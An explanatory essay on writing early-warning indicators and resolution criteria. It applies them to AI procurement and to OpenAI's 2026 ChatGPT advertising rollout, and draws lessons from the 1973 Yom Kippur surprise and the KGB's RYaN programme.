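# How to write early-warning indicators for changes in AI deployment and governance

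## What an early-warning indicator is and when it can be resolved

An early-warning indicator is an observable event, defined in advance, whose occurrence would make a larger change more likely. Dermatologists watch a mole for asymmetry, an irregular border and changes of colour. Economists watch for a country's foreign reserves to fall below a threshold. Both examples appear in *Indicators* (2012), a set of slides that the training firm Pherson Associates uses to teach the method to intelligence analysts.

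The method developed in American military intelligence after the Second World War. Pearl Harbor had shown that a war could begin without a declaration, and in the early Cold War the US government wanted analysts to work full-time looking for signs of the next surprise attack. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo (2002) set out what she had learned in some twenty-five years of that work. The text first circulated in the 1970s as a classified textbook.

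Forecasting platforms and prediction markets face the same problem. Strangers forecast the probability of a future event or bet money on it, and afterwards somebody has to rule Yes or No. Metaculus, a platform that collects and scores the forecasts of thousands of people, has developed a long set of rules for wording questions so that the ruling surprises nobody.

Early-warning indicators work fairly well for changes in how companies sell AI, who buys it, which governments restrict it and who pays when it causes harm, because most of these changes appear in contracts, orders, price lists or court rulings. The hard part is wording the indicators. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, describes a planning session at which US officers tried to define an unambiguous indicator of coming war. They contested each other's definitions, and after more than 90 minutes their views diverged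 more than when they began. Those officers shared a profession and were discussing one kind of event, so strangers reading about AI procurement are unlikely to agree more readily unless someone writes the definition down first.

### One example and its terms

Suppose a contractor writes software for a national government and builds all of it on a model from one AI supplier, Company X. The contractor's managers want to know early if the government will stop buying from Company X, because their product would then lose its customer.

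That larger change, the government's departure as a customer, is the shift. Some departments leave early and others let their contracts run out, so a year may pass before anyone can say confidently that the shift has happened. The managers can't wait that long, so they choose an indicator, a step the government would probably take on the way. Their indicator is a written order from the defence ministry that bars its offices from signing new contracts with Company X. In Grabo's military version, an indicator is a step that the adversary "should or may take in preparation for hostilities", and analysts list it as something to watch before there is any sign of it.

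An indication is evidence that the step has taken place. Grabo distinguishes it strictly from an indicator, which is an expectation. She counts almost anything as an indication, including a fragment of information or the absence of something expected. For the contractor, it might be the text of the order in an official register, a reporter's account of a leaked memo, or a renewal notice that doesn't arrive.

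She also distinguishes doubt about whether a reported event is real from doubt about what it means. If the only evidence of an order is a leaked memo, the order may not exist, so an analyst should write "if true, this indicates". Once the order is published, its existence is clear but what it means for the rest of the government's purchases is still uncertain, so the analyst should write "it may indicate". Resolution criteria, the written test that decides whether the indicator counts as Yes or No, can address doubt about whether the order exists, but doubt about what it means has to be expressed as a probability.

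A tripwire is an indicator with a response agreed in advance. The contractor's managers might agree in January that if the order appears, their engineers will start moving the software to a second supplier's model within ten working days. Heuer and Pherson, excerpted in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), recommend settling such decision points well ahead of time, though the response they have in mind is only a report that the assessment has changed. They recommend this because people who have taken a position tend to explain away new evidence, and a threshold they chose beforehand makes that harder.

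Lead time is the time between the indicator and the shift. If the engineers need three months and the other ministries follow the defence ministry within a week, the order is a good sign of the shift but comes too late to help the contractor. If the order appears but the rest of the government keeps buying, the order was a false alarm.

Indicators are an indirect way of watching for something, and Grabo's account of warning explains why they are necessary. She describes a warning as a hypothesis that may be "neither confirmed nor refuted until it is too late". Anyone can check in March whether the ministry has issued an order, even though nobody can yet check whether the government will lose power.

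### The parts of a resolvable question

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a test for whether a question is clear, which they credit to Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a clairvoyant who can see the whole future could answer it definitively. "Will the government stop buying from Company X?" fails this test. A clairvoyant who had seen every purchase of the coming year would still need to know whether the government counts as having stopped if the health ministry keeps buying, if offices use the model through a cloud company's contract, or if old contracts continue but nobody signs new ones.

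A version that passes might read like this:

> **Will the defence ministry bar its offices from buying Company X's AI products before July 1, 2027?** The question resolves Yes if, on or after January 1, 2027 and before July 1, 2027 (UTC), the defence ministry issues a written order that forbids all its offices to sign or renew contracts for Company X's AI products. Purchases through resellers and cloud providers count as purchases from Company X. The order counts from its date of issue, even if it takes effect later or a court suspends it. An order that allows case-by-case waivers counts. An order that covers only some branches of the ministry, or that treats all AI suppliers alike, does not count. The source is the ministry's public register of orders. If the register shows no such order by July 15, 2027, the question still resolves Yes if, by that date, two international news agencies have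 published reports that quote the order or an official's confirmation of it. Otherwise, it resolves No. If the ministry merges into another body, the successor takes its place. If Company X stops offering its products to the government before any order, the question is void.

Most of that length guards against some particular way in which earlier questions have gone wrong.

The event is an order because an order is an act with a written text. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* advises against events that depend on somebody saying particular words, such as a losing candidate conceding an election. People under pressure choose vague words, and readers then argue over whether the words were strong enough. They would argue, for example, over a minister's statement that he is "reviewing the relationship" with Company X. Similarly, the actor is one ministry because the parts of "the government"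 can disagree.

The threshold is "all its offices", with waivers allowed. Under a stricter threshold, such as no office anywhere in the government holding a licence, one overlooked laboratory could keep the answer at No for years after the shift.

The dates are absolute, and the question has a start date as well as an end date. The start date matters because the event may already have happened. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would introduce a certain feature before 2026, and it turned out that Facebook already had. The time zone matters because an order signed in Washington at nine in the evening on June 30 is signed on July 1 in UTC, which Metaculus uses when the author names no zone. An author who cares about timing can also ask the same question with several successive deadlines, called a deadline ladder, to distinguish an event that will probably happen eventually from one that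 will probably happen by June.

An indicator's resolution source is the document or body used to decide how it resolves. Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts a case from Tradesports, a betting exchange where traders bet on whether North Korea would launch a test missile by a certain date. The contract named the US Department of Defense as the source that would confirm a missile had left North Korean airspace. North Korea launched a missile, but the department declined to confirm that detail, which it treated as a matter of national security, and Tradesports settled the contract as No. An author who names a source may be interested in that body's behaviour or in the fact itself. Metaculus assumes the author means the fact unless told otherwise. Its staff also try to replace a defunct source with an equivalent, but it is safer for the author to name a fallback.

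The sentence that resolves the question as No when both sources are empty matters more than it looks. Metaculus has found that some questions can clearly resolve as Yes but have no clear way to resolve as No, which skews the forecasts because the only realistic outcomes are Yes and cancellation.

The last clause of the draft is a rule for annulling the question, which means cancelling it because its criteria can't be applied to what happened. Metaculus annuls a question when the facts are clear but have made one of its assumptions false, and resolves it as "Ambiguous" when the facts remain unclear, for example because press reports conflict. In either case, nobody gets a score, and someone who was relying on the question for warning gets nothing from it.

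Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two people read them diligently and interpret them differently, one of them will lose through no fault of their own. Its moderators reject most questions that would take more than about 15 minutes to resolve, a limit that anyone writing indicators could adopt. They also check that the title claims neither more nor less than the resolution criteria, which is why the draft's title mentions the defence ministry and not the government.

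### Two checklists that mostly agree

Intelligence analysts and forecasters each have a list of what makes an indicator good or bad. Heuer and Pherson want an indicator to be observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique, where "unique" means that it points to only one development. They measure uniqueness as diagnosticity, which is how much more probable the indicator is if that development is coming than if it isn't.

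*Best practices for question writing* lists faults to avoid in technical forecasting questions. A question is ambiguous if it uses a term with many meanings, such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). It is underspecified if it has no rule for an outcome that could well occur. For example, a question on whether machines transcribe speech better than people has no answer if a study finds them better in some settings and worse in most others. A spurious resolution fits the question's wording but not its intent. "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" would resolve Yes if the US government had nationalised Ford for its car factories, because Ford also had a self-driving research division. A trivial pathway is harder to notice. For example, the date of the first superhuman AI player of the video game Angry Birds is a poor measure of the game's difficulty if it depends almost entirely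 on whether anyone competent bothers to build one.

Side by side, with the contractor's problem as the test case, the lists look like this:

| Analysts' test | What it demands | Nearest fault on the forecasters' list | How a Company X indicator could fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observable | A reliable source will see the event and report it | Underspecification | The ministry issues the order and keeps it secret, and the question has no fallback |
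| Reliable | Different observers record the same thing | Ambiguity | Readers disagree over whether a "pause" in buying is a stop |
| Valid | The event measures the change at issue | Spurious resolution | A budget freeze on all software bars Company X along with everyone else |
| Diagnostic | The event is unlikely unless the shift is coming | Trivial pathway | A contract lapses because parliament passed the budget late |
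| Stable | The event stays worth watching and comes early | None | Officials learn that outsiders read the register and give the instruction by telephone |

The observable and reliable rows concern whether two strangers would agree on the answer, while validity and diagnosticity concern whether the answer would be useful. Gil calls a question ambiguous if it fails the first test and misaligned if it fails the second. A question can have one fault without the other, as with the Tradesports contract, which was unambiguous but misaligned.

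Stability has no counterpart among the criteria for forecasting questions, I think because a question ends at its deadline while an analyst may keep an indicator list for years. Pherson Associates warn that lists go stale as issues evolve, the original assumptions turn out to be wrong, and targets learn the indicators and adapt. An outdated list can also make its readers complacent, because nothing on it ever happens. Gil raises a related worry that when a market has a lot of money at stake, traders may try to bring about the event named in the criteria without the change it was meant to indicate.

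### What an indicator is worth

The likelihood ratio measures an indicator's diagnosticity. It is the probability of observing the indicator if the shift is coming, divided by the probability of observing it if the shift is not coming.

Say the contractor's managers put the chance of the shift at 10% before seeing anything. They judge that the defence ministry would issue its order in 60% of the cases where the government is on its way out, and in 10% of the cases where it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 6. Now imagine a thousand such situations. In 100 of them the shift is coming, and the order appears in 60. In the other 900 it appears in 90. So the order appears 150 times, and 60 of those times the shift follows:

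(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 40%

Compare a weaker indicator: a minister criticises Company X in public. Suppose this also happens in 60% of the cases where the shift is coming. But ministers complain about suppliers for all sorts of reasons, often just to get a lower price, so it happens in 50% of the other cases too. The ratio is 1.2:

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.51 ≈ 12%

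Both indicators have the same recall, meaning that each gives warning of 60% of the shifts that happen. But one quadruples the probability of a shift while the other barely changes it, because they differ in how often the event occurs when no shift is coming. Heuer and Pherson remark that analysts seldom check whether an indicator would also appear in a rival scenario. Their Indicators Validator makes this comparison without arithmetic, using a grid with scenarios along the top and indicators down the side. Analysts mark how likely each indicator is in each scenario, from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely", and discard those that are likely in all of them.

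Even the good indicator is a false alarm in 90 of its 150 appearances. It is still worth using, but the false alarms limit what a tripwire should set off. If losing the government's business would cost the contractor $10 million, and early preparation would prevent the whole loss, then preparation is worth up to $4 million when there is a 40% chance of that loss. At 12%, it is worth up to $1.2 million, only slightly more than the $1 million it was worth before the minister spoke.

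The arithmetic also shows how much bad wording can weaken an indicator. Suppose the draft question had left out the clause about orders that treat all suppliers alike, and a general freeze on AI purchases has a 10% chance of occurring in the period whether or not the shift is coming. The indicator would then occur in 64% of the cases with the shift and 19% of the cases without it. A Yes would raise the probability of the shift to about 27%, instead of 40%. Spurious resolutions and trivial pathways both weaken an indicator in this way, by making it more likely to occur when no shift is coming.

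These percentages are judgments, because there are too few governments to calculate them from past cases. The result depends more on the chance of the order without the shift than on its chance with the shift. If the chance with the shift were 80% rather than 60%, a Yes would raise the contractor's estimate of the chance of the shift to 47%. If the chance without the shift were 5% rather than 10%, a Yes would raise it to 57%. Time is therefore probably better spent on what else could cause the event than on how likely the shift is to produce it.

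Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that a good question needs both a likelihood ratio away from 1 and a real chance of the event happening. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of human extinction, but they put its probability below 1 in 100,000, so we learn almost nothing from watching for it in a normal year. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are far more likely but far less informative. They advise choosing events between these extremes.

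### Narrow wording and broad wording

The order is a narrow indicator because the government could stop using Company X without issuing it. The question would then work as written but provide no warning. Purchasing officers might get the instruction by telephone, the central purchasing office might drop Company X from its catalogue, or the contracts might lapse one at a time. Company X might also refuse the ministry's terms and withdraw, which would void the draft question even though the contractor had still lost its customer.

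Broad wording would cover every one of these. "Will the government substantially reduce its use of Company X?" includes the telephone call and the lapsed contracts, but people could disagree about what "substantially" means. Gil describes such a dispute over a 2016 bet between two people on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for less than $100. As the date approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and even "restaurant" meant, so they needed an arbiter, who was not certain of the verdict.

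Karger and colleagues call this the trade-off between rigor and relevance. One usual way to ease it is to keep the broad wording and name a trusted judge to rule on the spirit of the question, as Metaculus does with "resolution councils" for a few questions it considers especially important. Gil notes that forecasters may then end up predicting the judge's ruling rather than the event.

The author can instead replace the broad question with several narrow ones. Metaculus suggests breaking "Will the US decline as a world power?" into questions about GDP rankings, the dollar's reserve status and public debt. The forecasting company Good Judgment does this routinely and calls the result a question cluster, according to Luckbox's *Combining related forecasting questions into clusters can reveal bigger-picture insights*. Karger and colleagues want the questions in a cluster to correlate strongly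 with the shift and weakly with each other, so that each adds information. For Company X, the cluster might cover the ministry's order, removal from the purchasing catalogue, a 50% fall in the value of new contracts, and a public withdrawal by Company X.

Writing four questions takes more work than writing one, and each needs its own detailed resolution criteria. A contributor to *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, complains that Metaculus's long criteria already make questions slower to write and harder to understand, and that many still resolve ambiguously after moderators have reviewed them. With a cluster, someone also has to decide whether the contractor should start moving its software when only some of the events occur, for example if the order appears but the catalogue entry stays, or if contracts fall by half without an order.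 The managers can settle this in advance by writing down a rule, such as "any two of the four", before the first event occurs.

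## Two intelligence warning failures: Israel in 1973 and the Soviet search for signs of nuclear attack

People who watch indicators can miss a coming shift or see signs of one that isn't coming. Israeli military intelligence failed to anticipate the attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973, despite days of visible preparation. In the early 1980s, officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, searched abroad for signs of a nuclear attack and reported finding some, though no Western government intended one.

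### A war that analysts explained as an exercise

Israel relies on reservists to fill out its army, so in 1973 its defence depended on early warning. Major-General Eliyahu Ze'ira, the director of military intelligence, had promised the army enough warning to call up the reserves in an orderly way. He gave the warning at about 04:30 on October 6, Yom Kippur, and said that the war would begin at 18:00, but it began at about 14:00. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry, found in its interim report that Ze'ira had no grounds for so absolute a promise. The army had trusted it so completely that nobody had worked out a detailed plan for the regular troops to hold both fronts alone after a surprise attack.

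In the days before the war, Ze'ira's branch received numerous warning reports and could see Egyptian and Syrian forces massing along the front lines. The commission called the deployment unprecedented in its size and in the way the forces faced the fronts. Analysts decided that the Syrians were deploying for defence and that the Egyptians were holding a large exercise, as they had in earlier years. On October 5 the analysts began to lose confidence, but their summary still put war at "low probability" and even "lower than low". The Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974* describes a cabinet meeting that November at which the tourism minister asked why he had heard of a possible war only at noon on the day it began, when there had been information ten days earlier.

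The analysts held to a two-part assumption that Israelis came to call "the conception". Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, above all by hitting its main airfields, and Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. Egypt did not yet have that air power, so the analysts concluded that neither country would attack and that the tanks near the Suez Canal must be there for some other reason.

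The assumption was not foolish, because a precondition like this can be a very good indicator. If an adversary really can't attack without something, the absence of that thing is strong evidence of peace. The mistake was treating the precondition as certain, so that it overrode all other evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst is 90% sure of the conception and thinks there is a 10% chance of an attack this week if it is wrong. The overall chance of an attack is then 1%. Suppose a deployment this large would appear in 80% of the weeks before an attack and in 4% of other weeks, a likelihood ratio of 20. When the analyst sees it, the chance of an attack should rise from 1% to about 17%, and confidence in the conception should fall from 90% to about 76%. An analyst who is 100% sure of the conception would still put the chance of an attack at zero, however large the deployment.

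"Low probability" can describe both 1% and 17%, so the phrase hid the change that mattered to a country that needed time to mobilise. The commission thought the army should have acted on far less than certainty. In its view, the chief of staff, David Elazar, should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of that week to keep Israel's forces in proportion to those facing them. By the Friday morning he should have recommended an extensive one, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. This amounts to a tripwire based on the size of the opposing force, which observers could count, rather than on guesses about the enemy's plans.

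The exercise was also better cover than it looks in hindsight. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* reports testimony that at least 93% of Egypt's officers did not know two days beforehand that they were about to attack. Anything these officers said on the telephone or told an informant would have sounded the same whether or not a war was coming. Such evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and collecting more of it would only have reassured the analysts. The size of the deployment was more diagnostic because past exercises had been much smaller, so an exercise could explain why troops were there without necessarily explaining how many.

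Nobody inside the system was in a good position to point this out. Ze'ira's branch was the only body in the country that evaluated intelligence, so the cabinet and the chief of staff had no second opinion. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that one intelligence officer warned that Syria would attack, and his superiors reprimanded him for it. Brigadier-General Arye Shalev, who ran the research department, testified that he had reconsidered the conception from time to time, but the commission found that his department's evaluations had never departed from it. It is easy to reconsider an assumption without really testing it if nobody has written down beforehand what would count against it.

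The commission recommended that Ze'ira, Shalev and Elazar all lose their posts, and it found that the defence minister had behaved reasonably in following their advice. It declined to judge the ministers' parliamentary responsibility, which left the officers at the centre of its account. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* argues that the commission was wrong to focus on the conception and that documents from the period show this explanation to be false. How much of the disaster the conception explains is therefore open to argument, but it is much better established that analysts read an unprecedented deployment as an ordinary exercise.

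### What the KGB told its officers to watch

Soviet leaders remembered their country's failure to anticipate the German invasion of June 1941. At a closed conference of KGB managers in May 1981, KGB chairman Yuri Andropov and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev announced RYaN, a programme to make sure that they would not miss preparations for another attack. The name came from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Their worry grew as NATO prepared to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany from late 1983, because these missiles might destroy the Soviet command before it could respond.

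In February 1983 headquarters sent its London station a list of seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks, which Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, describe. Officers were to find out where British leaders would shelter, how much blood the blood banks held, and what the heads of churches and banks were doing. This list comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, and he published only its first page in facsimile. A much longer list survives in East German archives, the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984). It covers politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. The items include:

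- many official cars parked at the White House
- former presidents arriving in Washington
- officials leaving receptions and balls early, several at once
- a mass campaign for blood donations
- the slaughter of livestock and long-term storage of the meat
- the removal of nuclear weapons from stores and their distribution to units

By 1986 the catalogue had 292 indicators, and East German intelligence reported that it could cover 226 of them, to varying degrees.

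Most of these indicators also occur in peacetime. The White House car park fills up during a budget fight, and blood banks run campaigns when stocks are low. If each of the 292 indicators had a 5% chance of occurring in an ordinary month, a fully staffed watch would find about 15 of them every month, even with no attack in preparation.

The catalogue also discounted some innocent explanations in advance. It warned that museums might close "under the pretext of repair work" and that troops might stay in a state of readiness under the pretext of exercises. The Israelis had dismissed a real deployment as an exercise in 1973, so it was sensible for the KGB to tell its officers that an exercise might be a cover. But a watcher who treats every innocent explanation as a pretext cannot rule out an attack.

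Many of the indicators would also have been weak evidence even if an attack had been coming. Schaefer and colleagues point out that several, including the slaughter of cattle, mirrored the Warsaw Pact's own preparations for war. The framework suited an age when countries needed weeks to mobilise. A third of America's strategic nuclear forces stood on permanent alert, so a president could have launched a surprise attack without the country first storing meat.

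### Two items from the list

The likelihood ratio shows how much the items differed. In this example, which again uses invented figures, an analyst puts the chance that an attack is being prepared at 1 in 1,000 in any given month. The White House car park would be unusually full in 70% of the months when an attack was being prepared and in 35% of other months, a ratio of 2. Observers would see nuclear weapons being moved from storage to military units in 60% of the months when an attack was being prepared and in 2% of other months, a ratio of 30.

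| Sighting | If an attack is coming | If not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full car park | 70% | 35% | 2 | 0.2% |
| Weapons leave stores | 60% | 2% | 30 | 2.9% |
| Weapons seem to leave stores during a nuclear exercise | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.12% |

The second sighting deserves urgent attention, but the chance of an attack is still below 3% because an attack was so unlikely to begin with. The last row is included because exercises imitate real preparations for an attack. During a NATO exercise in November 1983, some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. A watcher who could not distinguish them from real warheads would have learned almost nothing from seeing them.

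Adding up weak signs can also mislead analysts if the signs share a cause. Ten independent indicators, each with a ratio of 2, would have a combined ratio of 1,024 and raise the chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to about 50%. But a full car park, lights on late in the Pentagon, cancelled speeches and ministers hurrying back from holiday are not independent. One crisis meeting can produce all of them, and it may be about something else, such as the American invasion of Grenada in October 1983. As far as Schaefer and colleagues could tell from the East German files, the two services never ranked or weighted the indicators, or decided how many would amount to a warning.

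### Reports that their authors did not believe

The arithmetic so far depends on officers reporting what they saw. Gordievsky said that stations had to report alarming information even when the officers themselves doubted it. Headquarters then became alarmed by the reports it had asked for, and demanded more. The Nuclear Museum quotes Yuri Shvets, a KGB officer in Washington, recalling that he and his colleagues would "count cars and cut facts out of whole cloth".

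Incentives like these can badly weaken even a good indicator. For the sighting with a ratio of 30, suppose that officers who have seen no weapons leave the stores still report it 20% of the time because headquarters wants to hear something. A report would then arrive in 68% of the months with an attack in preparation and in about 22% of the others. These false reports would reduce the ratio from 30 to about 3. Headquarters can't fix this by asking the same officers for more reports.

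Nobody can measure how far the distortion went because the crucial reports from November 1983 have not surfaced. Reports from the late 1980s have, and they are routine. The KGB's summary for May 1988 described Western activity as essentially ordinary. Vadim Bakatin, the service's last chairman, dismissed the programme as "window dressing" that produced regular reports that no country intended to bomb the USSR in the next few days. By then, the risk that nobody would read the reports was greater than the risk that they would cause panic.

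Israeli reporting was distorted in the opposite direction, because an officer who expects a reprimand for warning of war will report less than he suspects, while one who must supply warnings will report more. In both cases the reports reflect what superiors want to hear as well as what the enemy is doing. It helps to ask for a count and a comparison, such as the number of cars at 22:00 tonight against the average for the past thirty nights, so that officers cannot meet a demand for warnings just by calling activity "unusual". They can still lie about the numbers, so it also helps to have someone else check a few of the counts.

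### How close the alarm came to causing war

From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in a command-post exercise called Able Archer 83. Gordievsky later wrote that on November 8 or 9 Moscow sent its stations urgent telegrams that reported an alert at American bases and suggested that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. If Soviet leaders believed this, they might have struck first.

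American officials reviewed the episode twice and disagreed. In May 1984 the intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel, called that estimate overconfident. After reading hundreds of documents and drawing on more than 75 interviews, the board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried. It wrote that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on ...". Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) published the board's report in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* after a twelve-year fight for its release, and they regard it as the best evidence that the danger was real.

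The board relied heavily on what Soviet forces did, which included flying more than 36 intelligence flights around the exercise, suspending all other flights from November 4 to 10, and moving nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would deliver them. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, saw signs of a higher Soviet alert and chose not to match it. The board considered his decision fortunate but "ill-informed", because nobody had told him what such signs might mean. It also accused American analysts of making a grave error by assuming that Soviet leaders would believe what Americans knew about their own peaceful intentions. This resembles the Israeli mistake of 1973, because in both cases analysts let an assumption about the other side's thinking determine how they interpreted its military movements.

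The most thorough reply is Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't*, which draws on East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records. Miles argues that RYaN could not have warned of an attack because in 1983 it was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. East German military intelligence knew the script of the exercise in advance and reported that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. The Soviet Politburo, which would have had to approve a pre-emptive strike, discussed domestic matters at its first meeting afterwards. Soviet forces ended their alert on November 9, the day the NATO scenario turned to nuclear weapons, when anyone who feared a real attack would have had the most reason to stay on alert. Miles traces most of the case for a near-war to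 four versions of Gordievsky's recollections.

Miles's case also has gaps. The KGB's archives remain closed, many of his witnesses are former Soviet officials speaking years later, and a research project had already sent instructions to London. But his case is stronger on the main point. Both sides accept that some Soviet units raised their readiness, while the evidence that anyone in Moscow considered striking first is thin. At least one historian, Fischer, has moved towards Miles's view. *A Cold War Conundrum*, Fischer's 1997 CIA study, headed its conclusion "The War Scare Was for Real". But after the East German files appeared, he wrote that Gordievsky's accounts had mesmerised most commentators, himself above all, and that a more balanced reading was now possible.

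On that reading, RYaN was a false alarm in parts of the Soviet system, and the leadership probably never acted on it. Even so, a list of indicators gives poor protection if its users discount its alarms, because they will also discount a true one.

### What a list can and cannot do

Grabo wrote her handbook before RYaN began. In it she advised analysts to compile indicator lists from three kinds of knowledge: historical precedent and plain logic, the adversary's military doctrine, and the adversary's behaviour in recent wars or crises. The KGB based its cattle indicator on Soviet rather than American doctrine, contrary to her advice to use the adversary's.

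With a list made in this way, collectors know what to look for, and analysts can more easily recognise a scattered report as one step in a larger preparation. Grabo did not think the list could produce the warning. She insisted that warning is neither a compilation of facts nor the majority view, so ticking off items was not enough, whether there were 15 or 226. Analysts must judge the evidence as a whole, she said, because a few critical indications can outweigh many ordinary ones.

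Her successors have tried to describe the judgment that remains. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, drew seven principles from the literature and from practitioners. One is that warning requires a mindset "focused on possibilities over probabilities", which he contrasts with the usual analyst's habit of defending the most likely assessment. Israeli analysts had that habit in 1973. Taken literally, though, a focus on possibilities would justify watching the White House car park for signs of attack, since almost anything is possible. An analyst can avoid both errors by reporting an unlikely danger together with its probability, so that whoever has to act can weigh a 17% chance against the cost of a call-up.

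### Do structured techniques improve analysis?

Intelligence agencies responded to failures like these by teaching structured analytic techniques, step-by-step methods meant to expose assumptions and counter bias. Indicator lists are one of the most common. Another is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list every plausible explanation, check each piece of evidence against all of them, and reject the explanations that the evidence most contradicts. This method would, in principle, have suited the Israeli case well.

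The techniques are popular, but it is much less clear whether they work. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2014 review for the research organisation RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that none of the agencies they spoke to routinely measured the techniques' effect. They then read 63 intelligence papers. Six of 29 long CIA assessments posted over two weeks explicitly used a structured technique, as did 4 of 14 National Intelligence Council papers and 8 of 20 sampled CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers. Only one of the 29 CIA assessments set out indicators for tracking future events.

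Papers that used the techniques covered a wider range of outcomes and were somewhat better at separating assumptions from judgments. Papers without them more often assumed that present trends would continue. The reviewers did not check which papers turned out to be right. Analysts also chose when to use a technique, so better analysts, or those with more time, may have used them more. The RAND team presented the exercise as a pilot and warned against generalising from it.

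The experiments that Artner and colleagues collected had mixed results. In a 2000 Joint Military Intelligence College study, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of two controlled experiments and did little in the other. The Mitre Corporation found in 2004 that the analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias, but only among people with no professional background in intelligence. Philip Tetlock reported two experiments in 2005 in which developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Academic studies found that assigning a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view sometimes left people more confident in what they already believed.

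A later experiment is even less favourable to the analysis of competing hypotheses. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, compared two groups of analysts from the same cohort on a task where the correct probabilities were known. One group had just learned the method and used it, while the other was given no method. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate.

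Defenders of the techniques answer some of these criticisms. Heuer and Pherson argue that a method has "face validity" if its designers aimed it at a proven weakness in human thinking and it appears to succeed. They reply to Tetlock that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict one. Advocates also reply to analysts who complain that the techniques take too long, saying that structuring the analysis early saves time later in editing and coordination. The point about scenarios is fair. Face validity is a weaker defence, because critics dispute whether the method succeeds, and the KGB's catalogue would have looked valid to anyone who remembered 1941.

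None of these experiments tested indicator lists, so they don't show whether the technique that matters most here works. But in the 2018 study, the average error fell by 61% when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly and then combined the judgments of several analysts. The contractor's managers in the previous section could easily copy the second step. Each would write down, alone and before any order appears, how likely the order is with the shift and how likely without it, and they would average the answers.

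## Advertising in ChatGPT: announcement, test and full launch

Companies rarely hide a change in how they make money, because their customers have to know about it. OpenAI announced on its website that it would put advertising in ChatGPT, and later announced expansions to other countries there too. Even so, people could reasonably date the change to January, February, May or August 2026. The underlying change is OpenAI's move from relying on subscriptions and usage fees to relying on advertisers as well, and nobody can yet say that it is complete.

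### From a plan to $3 billion a year

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that combining advertising with AI was "uniquely unsettling", according to *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. On December 2, 2025, he issued an internal "code red" directive that paused all work on advertising, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. Six weeks later, on January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it was "not launching ads yet" but would start testing them in the United States "in the coming weeks".

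The test began on February 9 for logged-in adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) is a dated log of what followed, which the company updates in place. On March 26 OpenAI said Canada, Australia and New Zealand would be next, and ads went live there on April 16 and 17, according to The Keyword. In early May OpenAI let US businesses of all sizes buy ads through a self-service tool, according to Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'*. On May 7 OpenAI promised ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and on August 11 it confirmed that they had launched.

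Growth then sped up. OpenAI announced on August 18, in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), that ads would launch in 31 European countries within a week or so. By August 31 ads were available in more than 40 countries and bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In early December the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that the rate had risen from $2 billion before the holiday period to $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales of November 30, according to EconoTimes's *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

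The reported number of countries with ChatGPT ads varies by source. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, counted 63 countries where businesses could buy ads by September 24, up from only the United States in April, although Canadians were already seeing ads that month. EconoTimes puts the total at 89 in August, when OpenAI's figure was "over 40".

OpenAI never declared a full launch. It called the February release a "test" and later a "pilot". On August 31 it said it had reached $1 billion "in less than 200 days after launch", evidently counting from the February test. An indicator that required the company to use the word "launch" would have missed the first six months.

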